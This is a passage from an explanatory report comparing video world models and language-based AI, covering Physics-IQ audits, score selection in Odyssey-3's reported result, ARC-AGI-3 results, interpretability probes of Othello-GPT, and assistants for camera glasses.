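S measures overlap in where things move, T in where and when they move, and W in where and how much they move. M is the average squared difference between pixels, so lower is better. The values marked 0 come from comparing the two real takes. The final score is the average over 198 videos, usually multiplied by 100.

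A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean a model got 60% of the experiments right. A motionless video scores zero on the three overlap measures, but if its pixel error is twice that of a real repeat, it gets 12.5 points. Some subjects also count far more than others. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), 38 of the 66 experiments are about solid mechanics and only 2 are about magnetism, so a model that failed completely at magnetism would lose just 3 points.

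The first results, for generators including OpenAI's Sora, showed that their physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later audited the test and found that some of its scores measured things other than physical understanding. The text descriptions of 69 of the 198 videos were unclear. One did not indicate how fast a ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, so a generator could reasonably show the ball stopping early. Fifty-nine videos, including 20 of those with unclear descriptions, contained movement unrelated to the physical effect being tested, such as a turning platform.

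The researchers rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and gave every video equal weight. They then ran six image-to-video models four times each under the old and new rules. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Four of the fifteen pairs of models changed order. The better descriptions and cleaner videos caused these changes; the new formula alone did not affect the ranking.

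Even on the corrected test, a good score covers only five seconds of movement in experiments where the model takes no action. It is still stronger evidence than a good score on a surprise test, because the model has to produce the outcome rather than just react to it.

### How to read Odyssey-3's score

*Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (2026) reports that Odyssey-3 Pro has the best published result on Physics-IQ Verified. Odyssey announced the score of 66.1 on 8 October 2026, and IT之家's *66.1 分登顶* also reported it as a record. Odyssey used the video-to-video format, so its score can't be compared with those of the six image-to-video models that Rädsch and colleagues tested.

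According to Inc. Russia, Odyssey obtained the figure by having the model generate eight videos for each experiment and using a selection method to choose one. Odyssey did this in a single run, but the benchmark's rules require four runs and a standard deviation for a record. Without selection, the average of four runs was 63.37.

Choosing from eight attempts can raise a score considerably. If the scores of repeated attempts follow a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect selector could therefore produce the whole 2.7-point gap even if attempts at the same experiment typically differed by only 2 points. Luck in a single run is less likely to explain the gap, because each run's score is an average over 198 videos and most random differences should cancel out.

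Selecting among several generated videos can be legitimate. *GEOPHYS*, for example, used Physics-IQ to test a program that does this. A developer who sells such a program with the generator may fairly report their combined score. But 66.1 is then the score for the combination, which uses about eight times as much computation, and the model's own score is 63.37.

Choosing only the most plausible video can harm planning by hiding risks. If a push tips a cup over one time in four, eight rollouts would show about two falls, which a planner could use to estimate the risk. The most plausible video would probably show the cup standing, so the planner would see no sign that it might fall.

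Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey also evaluated Odyssey-3 on another test, WorldMark. By Odyssey's own evaluation, the model came first in three of four categories, with scores between 76.3 and 79.0. It scored higher, 80.6, in the remaining category but came third. The categories evidently differ in difficulty, so a score means little unless it is compared with those of other models.

### Outside the training range

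Physics-IQ usually can't show whether a commercial model inferred how a domino would fall or had trained on thousands of similar clips, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Better scoring cannot fix this. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own video models on simulated balls and blocks, so they knew exactly which speeds, sizes and combinations the training videos contained.

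In the simplest world, a ball moves at constant speed. The model receives three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. With 3 million training videos, the average error in speed was 0.012 for balls within the training range, of which the measuring software alone accounted for 0.010. For balls outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more videos nor larger models reliably reduced this error, and the results were similar for collisions and falling balls.

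Further experiments suggested that the models imitated the most similar training videos instead of learning a rule. When a model had trained only on fast balls, slow balls sped up after the opening frames. If the training videos also included fast balls moving the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. In another test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given the start of a video with a blue ball, and the ball turned into a square. The same pattern held in all 1,400 tests of this kind, so colour mattered more than shape in determining which videos the model imitated. Earlier research had found similar imitation in LLMs doing addition.

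The models did much better when the new case lay between familiar ones. If the training data left out a wide range of middle speeds, the model's predictions for balls at those speeds drifted towards the fast or slow examples. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model mostly predicted the right speed. Putting back part of the missing range also helped, even with the same total number of videos.

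Results were similar for new combinations of objects. In a more complicated world, each scene had four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. After training on 6 combinations, the largest model produced physically implausible videos for 67% of test scenes with unfamiliar combinations, compared with 10% after training on 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, but lack of variety was probably the main problem, because the model trained on 6 combinations produced implausible videos only 3% of the time when the combination was familiar.

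Gaps in a video collection are hard to fill because speed, weight, friction, shape and camera angle all vary at once. Ten levels of each already give 100,000 combinations, and the real world has many more than five such quantities. Supporters of video models can reasonably reply that a large enough collection will leave few gaps, but planning makes that harder to achieve, because a planner tries thousands of actions, including strange ones that no person in the training videos would have attempted.

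The models in these experiments had at most 456 million parameters and trained from scratch on flat shapes, so their failures don't show that a current model with tens of billions of parameters would turn a ball into a square. But more recent work has found related weaknesses. *Apple-π* (2026) tested video models on scenes that involve gravity, momentum or inertia, and on scenes that combine several laws. The models generally did worse on the combinations, where the speed and position left by one event have to carry over into the next. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Models with a stronger component for understanding the scene scored higher, but their scores also fell on real scenes.

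*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* similarly concludes that video models learn regularities, such as that objects usually fall, without enforcing physical laws. This defect is less serious than it may sound, since people also catch balls without solving Newton's equations. It matters more to a robot how far beyond familiar conditions the regularities hold, and only tests with known training data can measure this directly.

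### Whether better predictions bring better control

A model with a better prediction score can be worse for planning, because the score averages over all cases, while a planner takes the action with the best predicted result. Suppose a cup stands 9.5 centimetres from the edge of a table, and a robot can push it any whole number of centimetres from 1 to 10 towards the edge. The robot should bring the cup as close to the edge as possible without letting it fall.

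Model A adds 0.4 centimetres to every prediction. It predicts 9.4 centimetres for the ninth push and a fall for the tenth, so the planner correctly chooses the ninth. Model B predicts the first nine pushes exactly but predicts 9.4 centimetres for the tenth, so the planner chooses the tenth and the cup falls every time. Yet B's average error is 0.06 centimetres, less than a sixth of A's.

This kind of mismatch appeared in the planning experiments described earlier, where some accurate models still planned badly. Surprise scores can mislead in the same way. V-JEPA did very well on the original IntPhys, but DINO encoders led to better plans than V-JEPA's.

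Bad predictions still do harm, as they did in Jia and colleagues' Metaworld tests. Predictions need to be accurate where a decision depends on them, and a general score may not measure that.

None of these experiments establishes how well a public score such as Physics-IQ predicts success on a robot. To find out, researchers would have to test many models with the same planner, robot and tasks, then compare the models' ranking by success on the robot with their ranking by public score. A rank correlation is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it would have to reach about 0.89 with six models, or about 0.45 with twenty. Wang and colleagues list evaluating world models by their usefulness for other tasks as a direction for future research.

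Companies already demonstrate uses for their world models. Odyssey says that a humanoid robot using Odyssey-3 kept working when the lighting changed, while standard robot policies failed. According to Inc. Russia, it also says that a controller trained on about two hours of the game *Grand Theft Auto V* could play *Red Dead Redemption 2* without further training. Success in a second game is the right kind of evidence because it tests the model under conditions new to the controller. But without success rates or a comparison with the same controller on another video model, the demonstration can't show how much Odyssey-3 contributed.

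### Questions to ask about a new claim

- **Did the test include conditions missing from the training data?** New scenes are not enough if the speeds, shapes and combinations are familiar. When a developer keeps its training data secret, a high score may reflect similar examples.
- **Did anyone intervene?** Motamed and colleagues (2026), in the published version of the Physics-IQ paper, say that a model which only watches has almost no way to tell correlation from causation. A convincing test starts several rollouts from the same scene, changes only the action, and compares each one with what really happens.
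- **How long was the rollout?** Five good seconds say little about five minutes. *WorldOdysseyBench* (2026) tests long sessions and checks the response to each action frame by frame, because a score for the whole path can hide mistakes. For example, a model that ignores a left turn and then an equal right turn still ends up facing the correct way.
- **How many runs were there, and did anyone select the results?** The average and the spread are more informative than the best attempt. The date matters too, since Rädsch and colleagues found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.
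- **Who ran the test?** An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's technical blog lists Physics-IQ among the tests on which Cosmos 3 leads, but a version of Cosmos 3 came fourth of six in the audit by Rädsch and colleagues. Both statements could be true if the model sizes, rules or competitors differed. Test makers can have interests as well: Google DeepMind, which develops Genie, helped create Physics-IQ Verified. The safest evidence comes from outsiders who can run the model themselves and publish every result.

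## What current language-based models can and cannot do by comparison

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a language model could never learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would not know it.

About a year later, GPT-4 handled such questions easily, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). But GPT-4 also accepted images, so it was not a pure test of learning from text. A similar dispute over GPT-3 is more informative because that model had trained only on text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published everyday reasoning questions that older models failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3, adding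 a similar new question each time in case OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's examples. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that some of his examples no longer produced errors, but argued that the general problems, including physical reasoning, remained.

LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it. Writers describe plates on trolleys and passengers on trains, and a model can generalise from those to a cup on a table. However, a correct answer in words leaves out the quantities. A cup stays in place on a moving table only if the table's acceleration is below μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.5, the limit is 4.9 metres per second squared. An LLM can write down this formula, but a robot also has to estimate μ for the cup in front of it.

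In his April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun listed other things that AI cannot do, including clearing the dinner table and solving new problems at first sight. The table compares the most common such claims with the evidence.

| Capability | Evidence for language-based models | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | Right answers to everyday questions in words; about half right on a 2025 test with images and video | Judging amounts, and judging events on video |
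| Solving unfamiliar problems at first sight | 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 | Reliability when familiar rules combine in unfamiliar ways |
| Learning an environment's rules by acting | 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, depending on its memory tools | Evidence from noisy, continuous environments |
| Lasting memory | Saved notes and summaries | Keeping track of places and objects over hours of video |
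| Learning after deployment | Learning within a session and from saved notes | Lasting improvement of the model itself |
| Household manipulation | 50% at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | Reliability and long tasks |
| Learning to drive in about 20 hours | Driverless taxis in some cities, after vastly more practice | Learning from so little practice |

### Physical and spatial tests

Vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash on IntPhys 2, did badly on tests of physical reasoning in 2025. PhysBench contains about 10,000 questions on images and video, such as which of two objects is heavier or what will happen next. People answered about 96% correctly, while GPT-4o answered about half correctly. Both models are now old, so these scores don't measure the current gap between models and people.

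Language-based models have quickly narrowed their gap with people on spatial questions. VSI-Bench tests models with questions about video tours of real rooms, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture are. When it appeared in late 2024, the best model scored about 45% and people about 79%. A year later *Cambrian-S*, a project whose researchers included LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, trained a fairly small vision-language model on 590,000 spatial questions and reached 67.5%. Much of the earlier weakness therefore came from a lack of suitable training data, which the researchers could supply without abandoning language models.

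Training on the kind of question used in a test may also raise the score more than it improves general spatial understanding. The same doubt applies to the puzzles on which language models have improved the most.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on this test in July 2026.

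*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed examples with games that the solver has to explore. On each turn, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to work out for itself which cells form an object, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, so a score of 62.7% does not mean it solved 62.7% of the games.

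People can solve every game, though not necessarily every person can. According to the technical report, as quoted by Elektrine, ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed all its levels at first exposure. Six or more people solved many of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. Two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 records of their play and reasoning. One of the common failures it describes is "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model worked out what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. LeCun could fairly have cited this as support for his position.

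Scores then rose quickly. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With OpenAI's own context tools, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with those tools, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

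ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. This describes the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that determines its actions. But it would be hard to use fewer actions than most people without predicting what those actions will do.

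Other developers have made language models build their world models explicitly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, which works in four steps:

1. The language model turns the grid into objects and variables, such as a block and its position.
2. It writes a program that computes how each action changes them.
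3. The harness tests the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model corrects any mistakes.
4. The model searches for a plan inside the program, carries it out, and revises the program if a prediction fails.

The program in the second step is a world model in the strict sense, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model's parameters, and reached 99% with two of Anthropic's models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system, Tycho, at 100% on the public games for $2,986.

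ARC Prize has not verified either result, and developers can adjust a harness to games they can play themselves. Schema also reruns games with poor scores at a stronger setting and keeps the better result, but reruns alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 95%. LeCun's claim that LLM-based agents cannot imagine the effects of actions is therefore wrong for environments of this kind.

Those environments are much simpler than a kitchen. R&D World reports that ARC Prize itself does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are bounded and deterministic. If an action moves a block one cell, it will always do so in the same situation, so a single trial can reveal the rule. If a push moves a cup 4 centimetres half of the time, a robot would need about 400 pushes to estimate that probability to within 5 percentage points. It would also have to find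 the cup in a camera image, where an object has no uniform colour and another object can block it from view.

The games may also be more familiar to newer models than they look. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The video models of Kang and colleagues had similar difficulty with combinations missing from their training data.

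LeCun never treated such puzzles as decisive. When Lex Fridman asked him in 2022 about Chollet's earlier test, he called it "outside of my radar screen" and not very relevant in the short term. He thought machines should learn basic physics first. The games are therefore weak evidence against his views on robots, but good evidence against his broader statements about LLMs.

### Memory and learning after deployment

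Astra's two scores differ mostly because of memory. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's tools also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compress the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested both setups at several reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context tools |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, costing $48,090 | 98.4%, costing $19,285 |
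| High | 54.8%, costing $40,705 | 99.9%, costing $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, costing $37,317 | 98.4%, costing $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, costing $26,098 | 98.6%, costing $17,332 |

More reasoning helps a great deal when the model uses the standard harness, but hardly at all when it has the context tools. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on each turn, and more effort lets it do so more accurately. The runs with better memory also cost less.

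OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's overall score of 38.3% with the settings to its official 7.8%, but that would be a fivefold increase, not a tripling. The 38.3% is about triple the 13.3% that Sol scored on the public games, so it is probably also for those games. OpenAI's claim to have overtaken Opus 5 is therefore doubtful, because Opus 5's 30.2% is for the unpublished games.

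It is debatable whether the higher scores should count. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says that many researchers object to Astra's 99.9% because rival developers cannot use OpenAI's tools. Chollet had been more lenient about Sol's settings. He considers general settings fair if all of a company's customers can use them and the company reports the cost, but not a harness built specifically for the test. The 62.7% figure is safer for comparing companies, but 99.9% is more relevant to what a language-based system can do, since nobody would deliberately deploy an agent that forgets its reasoning after each action.

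LeCun's list for AMI Labs includes persistent memory of facts, past events and how to do things. An LLM agent can save notes to files and read them in a later session, which works as long as the model recorded the right details. Recording the right details is easier for a conversation than for camera footage, because nobody can write down every object in a house in case a question about it comes up.

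*Cambrian-S* tested visual memory with videos up to several hours long, including a task that required counting objects across many rooms. The researchers combined their vision-language model with a predictor of the next frame's representation, and used unexpected frames to divide the video into events. This hybrid of the two approaches outperformed ordinary models. In *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025), Udandarao and colleagues then played each video several times in a row, which doesn't change the number of different objects. The model's accuracy fell from 42% to 0%, apparently because it counted the same objects again on each repeat. Combining prediction with language had not given the system a lasting map of where it had been. On another task, which was meant to require long visual memory, a simple program that kept only a few relevant frames scored about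 95%.

Learning after deployment is a separate problem. In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns a new game within about an hour, but its parameters stay the same, and without saved notes it would start the next session knowing nothing about that game. Developers could keep training a deployed model on its own experience, but they mostly avoid this because new training can damage old abilities and they would have to repeat their safety tests. World models have no demonstrated advantage here. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel also kept fixed parameters after training. LeCun's proposal to correct the world model after an unexpected result is sensible, but no one has yet shown it working over months of use.

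### Housework

LeCun says that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without having practised. Robots can do parts of such a job. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed its model π0.5, built on a vision-language model, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. But in later experiments by Kareer and colleagues, the same model tidied a dresser in an unfamiliar home only half the time, even with the help of human video.

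Longer jobs are harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 simulated household tasks, such as putting away groceries, with 200 human demonstrations for each. The winning team, which adapted π0.5, earned 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer models have probably improved on this, but Nvidia reported only 36.8% for Cosmos 3 on the RoboLab test in 2026.

Companies sell household robots with human help for tasks the robots can't do alone. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said a remote operator could guide the robot through chores it hadn't been trained to do. Demonstration videos are therefore poor evidence of what a robot can do on its own unless the maker states whether a person was controlling it.

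World models also fall short on physical tasks. In tests on real robot arms, V-JEPA 2-AC moved a single cup or box, using pictures of the intermediate stages that people had prepared. Neither approach has come close to matching a ten-year-old at clearing a table, and most of the robots that have come closest are built on a vision-language model.

### Driving

LeCun has long asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a self-driving system needs millions of hours of practice. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so part of his question is out of date. But in his lecture he asks for a "Level-5" car, which can drive anywhere a person can, and Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has prepared for.

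A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also draws on years of earlier experience. In the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun agrees that this background knowledge explains the difference between teenagers and machines. At the number of waking hours per year he assumes for a four-year-old, a 17-year-old has been awake for 68,000 hours, and driving lessons add 0.03%. A fair test would allow a system any amount of pretraining on other data, followed by 20 hours at the wheel.

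LeCun's favourite illustration is a road beside a cliff. A learner with no model of the world would have to drive off the edge thousands of times to learn not to. An LLM already knows this from text, so text can supply some of the background for driving, but not the skill of judging a gap in traffic. Waymo combined the two in EMMA (2024), an experimental system built on Gemini that writes the car's future path as text. EMMA did well on recorded drives, but it could process only a few frames at a time and couldn't use laser sensors. It also trained on far more than 20 hours of driving, so it doesn't meet LeCun's challenge about efficient learning.

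### Whether predicting the next word builds a world model

The results so far concern behaviour. A model might behave well because it has learned how its environment works, or because it has memorised many shortcuts that happen to work on the test but may fail when conditions change. To find out which, researchers have looked inside networks trained on small artificial worlds, where they know the true state.

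In the best-known experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The list named only the squares, such as "E3", and they never gave the network the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

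The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal representations. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a probe reading from a network that had not been trained on the game. To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered a representation so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of a state that never appears directly in the data.

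Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a simple linear probe can read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations if it labels pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. But *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) suggests that the network computes the board from many separate rules of thumb, each valid in certain positions. The network has a usable representation of the board, but it doesn't seem to derive it from one compact set of rules.

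In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed how such a patchwork can fail. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. This is a weak test because the same few turns are legal at most corners, so a network can do well without representing its location.

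Better tests of whether a network has learned a city's street map compare whole routes. On a grid of two-way streets, going one block north and then one east leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so a network with a correct map must allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different corners, the network must allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, even if the difference appears only several turns later. The networks often failed these tests, and the maps researchers reconstructed from their predictions contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, one network's share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

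Networks trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on the shortest routes, and training on random Othello games also produced a more coherent model than training on championship games. Experts avoid bad positions, so records of their games leave out most of what can happen, and human demonstrations for robots have the same gap.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues turned to orbits. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Newton's law of gravitation would explain all of these orbits:

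F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force, G a constant, m₁ and m₂ the two masses and r the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet, then had a program search for a formula that matched its outputs. The formula was nonsense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning the law behind them. General LLMs, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to apply Newton's law when predicting forces from a few examples.

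The network in this study learned from observations rather than text, by predicting where each planet would go next. That is close to what LeCun recommends, so although critics of LLMs often cite the study, its result is a warning about prediction in general.

Ziming Liu and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that small changes in training can correct the failure. They let the network output positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a fixed list, and added noise to its inputs so that it would tolerate its own errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it developed representations of the forces. A network with a long history can fit the whole curve, but one that receives only recent positions has to work out how the planet is accelerating. The restriction works here because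 the last few positions are enough to predict the planet's motion. It would be a handicap in a kitchen, where a model may need to remember a cup that has been hidden behind a box for ten minutes.

### A theorem about general agents

*General Agents Need World Models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. It also proves that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices.

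The cup example shows how to recover a world model from an agent's choices. Suppose a push moves the cup exactly 4 centimetres with probability p, and the agent can put the cup back and try again. We let it choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes: the cup moves 4 centimetres at most k times, or more than k times. The agent has to commit to a goal with its first action. If k is 10 and p is one-half, a competent agent chooses "more than 10". As we raise k, it switches to the other goal at about 50. Dividing 50 by 100 gives 0.5, the probability it was acting on. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole world model.

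If p̂ is the probability extracted in this way, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle. δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often. For p = 0.5, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.07. With n = 2, it could be as large as 0.71, so the guarantee is useless. The paper separately proves that an agent pursuing only immediate goals does not need a world model.

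The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent observes the state completely, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A cup that breaks violates the last assumption because the agent cannot restore it, and an opaque cup violates the third because the agent cannot see what is inside. The agent must also do well on every combination of goals up to length n, including pointless ones such as counting pushes. Nobody has shown that a current LLM agent meets this standard in a realistic environment.

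The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent stores its knowledge. An outsider can compute the world model from the agent's choices, but the agent need not contain a separate predictor or run any rollouts. An enormous table with the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. It supports LeCun's view that general competence requires a world model, but gives no reason to think that an LLM cannot acquire one. If a language-based agent became general enough, the theorem would imply that it had acquired a world model, though that model could be implicit, in Oh's terms.

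### How far the two routes have merged

Few leading systems are now purely language models or purely world models. Language models train on images and video, and many of the best robot policies started as vision-language models. World action models also predict future observations. Video generators, in turn, now use language models. Gemini directs Genie 4, and a language model writes the schedule of events for PAN 2.

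Schema and Tycho combine language models and world models in another way, by having the language model write the world model as a program. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a language model with 32 billion parameters, instead learned prediction in training. It trained on records of running programs to predict how each line changes the values in the computer's memory. It still predicts the next token, but because its tokens describe states and actions, it is also an action-conditioned world model of software.

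LeCun and researchers close to him have also applied JEPA to language. In *LLM-JEPA* (2025), he and two colleagues trained language models to predict the representation of one version of a text from another, such as a piece of code from its description, while still predicting the next token. *VL-JEPA* (2025), on which Pascale Fung worked, answers questions about images and video by predicting the representation of the answer, and turns it into words only when needed. It matched or beat a comparable model that generated words directly, despite having half as many trainable parameters.

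Dina reports that in July 2026 LeCun still considered LLMs useful but unable to reach real intelligence. That claim is hard to test now that a product described as a language model may have learned from video, practised by acting and written its own simulator. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about which model should control the system. LeCun wants a predictor of abstract representations to choose the actions, with language as one input among several, while most large AI companies use a language model for control and give it other models as tools. The language-model approach is well ahead on software and puzzles, but neither approach has produced a good enough result in physical work to settle the matter.

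## What this means for glasses, wristbands and implants

Camera glasses record much the same scene as a robot's camera, but they have no robotic arms, so they can influence events only by showing or telling the wearer something. They therefore need to predict what the wearer will do as well as how objects will move. *Embodied AI Agents*, which Pascale Fung wrote with colleagues at Meta before she co-founded AMI Labs, describes what this would require. Meta sells such glasses, so the paper describes a product plan as well as a field of research.

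### Removing a bicycle pedal

Suppose a person wearing camera glasses wants to replace the left pedal of a bicycle. They put a washer on the floor behind them, fit a spanner to the pedal and turn it anticlockwise, which loosens most bolts. But the left pedal has a reversed thread, so this tightens it.

With current glasses, the wearer has to notice that something is wrong and ask. Meta's glasses capture the scene after a voice command or a gesture, and a vision-language model answers. The model would probably answer this question well, because many repair guides mention the reversed thread. In December 2024, Meta added a "live AI" mode that lets the wearer hold a conversation about continuous video, and said the feature would eventually make suggestions before the wearer asked.

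An assistant that speaks first has to work out several things that the wearer's question would otherwise have told it:

- **Where things are.** The washer is out of view, and the wearer will want it in five minutes.
- **What the wearer wants.** The anticlockwise push is a mistake if the goal is to remove the pedal, but correct if the pedal was loose and the wearer wants to tighten it.
- **What will happen next.** A warning is most useful before the wearer leans on the spanner.
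- **Whether to speak.** The wearer may already know about the thread and be correcting the grip.

Fung and her colleagues divide this work between a physical world model, which predicts what happens to objects, and a mental world model, which represents the wearer's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, adopts the same division and calls the mental model a "social extension" of the physical one. In the example, the physical model predicts that the pedal will tighten, but the mental model infers that the wearer expects it to loosen, and this difference gives the assistant a reason to speak.

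The physical model might not learn which way the thread runs, because video rarely shows it, but a language model can learn this from a single sentence. One design in *Embodied AI Agents*, the Vision-Language World Model, therefore makes its predictions in words. It trains on unlabelled video and writes out a sequence of actions and the states that follow them, such as "the battery is installed". On a test of how well models help people plan, it raised the success rate by 20% over prompting existing models, a relative gain that would turn a rate of 30% into 36%. The paper also suggests a planner based on JEPA, but reports no results for it on wearable devices.

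### Finding the washer and inferring the goal

Remembering where the washer went is hard because a model's working memory is limited, and storing the raw recordings only postpones searching them. EgoLife, a collection of 266 hours of video from six people, tests how well models answer questions about long recordings. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026), which describes an assistant for smart glasses, cites a best score of 42.6% for the model EgoGPT. EgoGPT indexed the recordings and then ran a language model over the whole dataset several times, which is too slow to help someone in the middle of a repair.

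The best evidence on goals comes from Meta. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench, which uses 3,477 recordings, each about 30 seconds long, of 348 people acting out everyday scenes while wearing research glasses. In one script, the wearer puts an object in a recycling bin and looks at a different kind of object, with the goal of finding out whether the second can be recycled. To infer the goal, a model receives the video, a transcript of the sound, the contents of apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of earlier recordings of the same person.

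When the models chose among four possible goals, the best model was right 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When they had to propose a goal themselves, as real glasses would, the best model produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, are now old, so current ones may do better. The human score may overstate how well people do, because it comes from 586 recordings on which annotators agreed closely.

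Every recording in WAGIBench comes with a goal that the assistant could help with, so the benchmark can't test whether a model offers help only when it is needed. In an ordinary hour, people need help only occasionally. The scenes were also scripted to contain the necessary clues, whereas someone repairing a bicycle may give no visible sign of whether they are loosening the pedal or tightening it.

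### Anticipating the next action

Researchers usually test anticipation on Epic-Kitchens-100, about 100 hours of video that people filmed with head cameras in 45 kitchens. The model receives a clip that ends one second before an action begins and has to predict which of 3,568 actions comes next, each labeled with a verb and a noun, such as "open fridge".

V-JEPA 2 scores 39.7 on this test. The measure, mean-class recall-at-5, takes three steps to compute:

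1. For each clip, take the five actions to which the model gives the highest scores, and count a success if the correct one is among them.
2. For each kind of action, calculate the percentage of successes.
3. Average these percentages, giving every kind of action the same weight.

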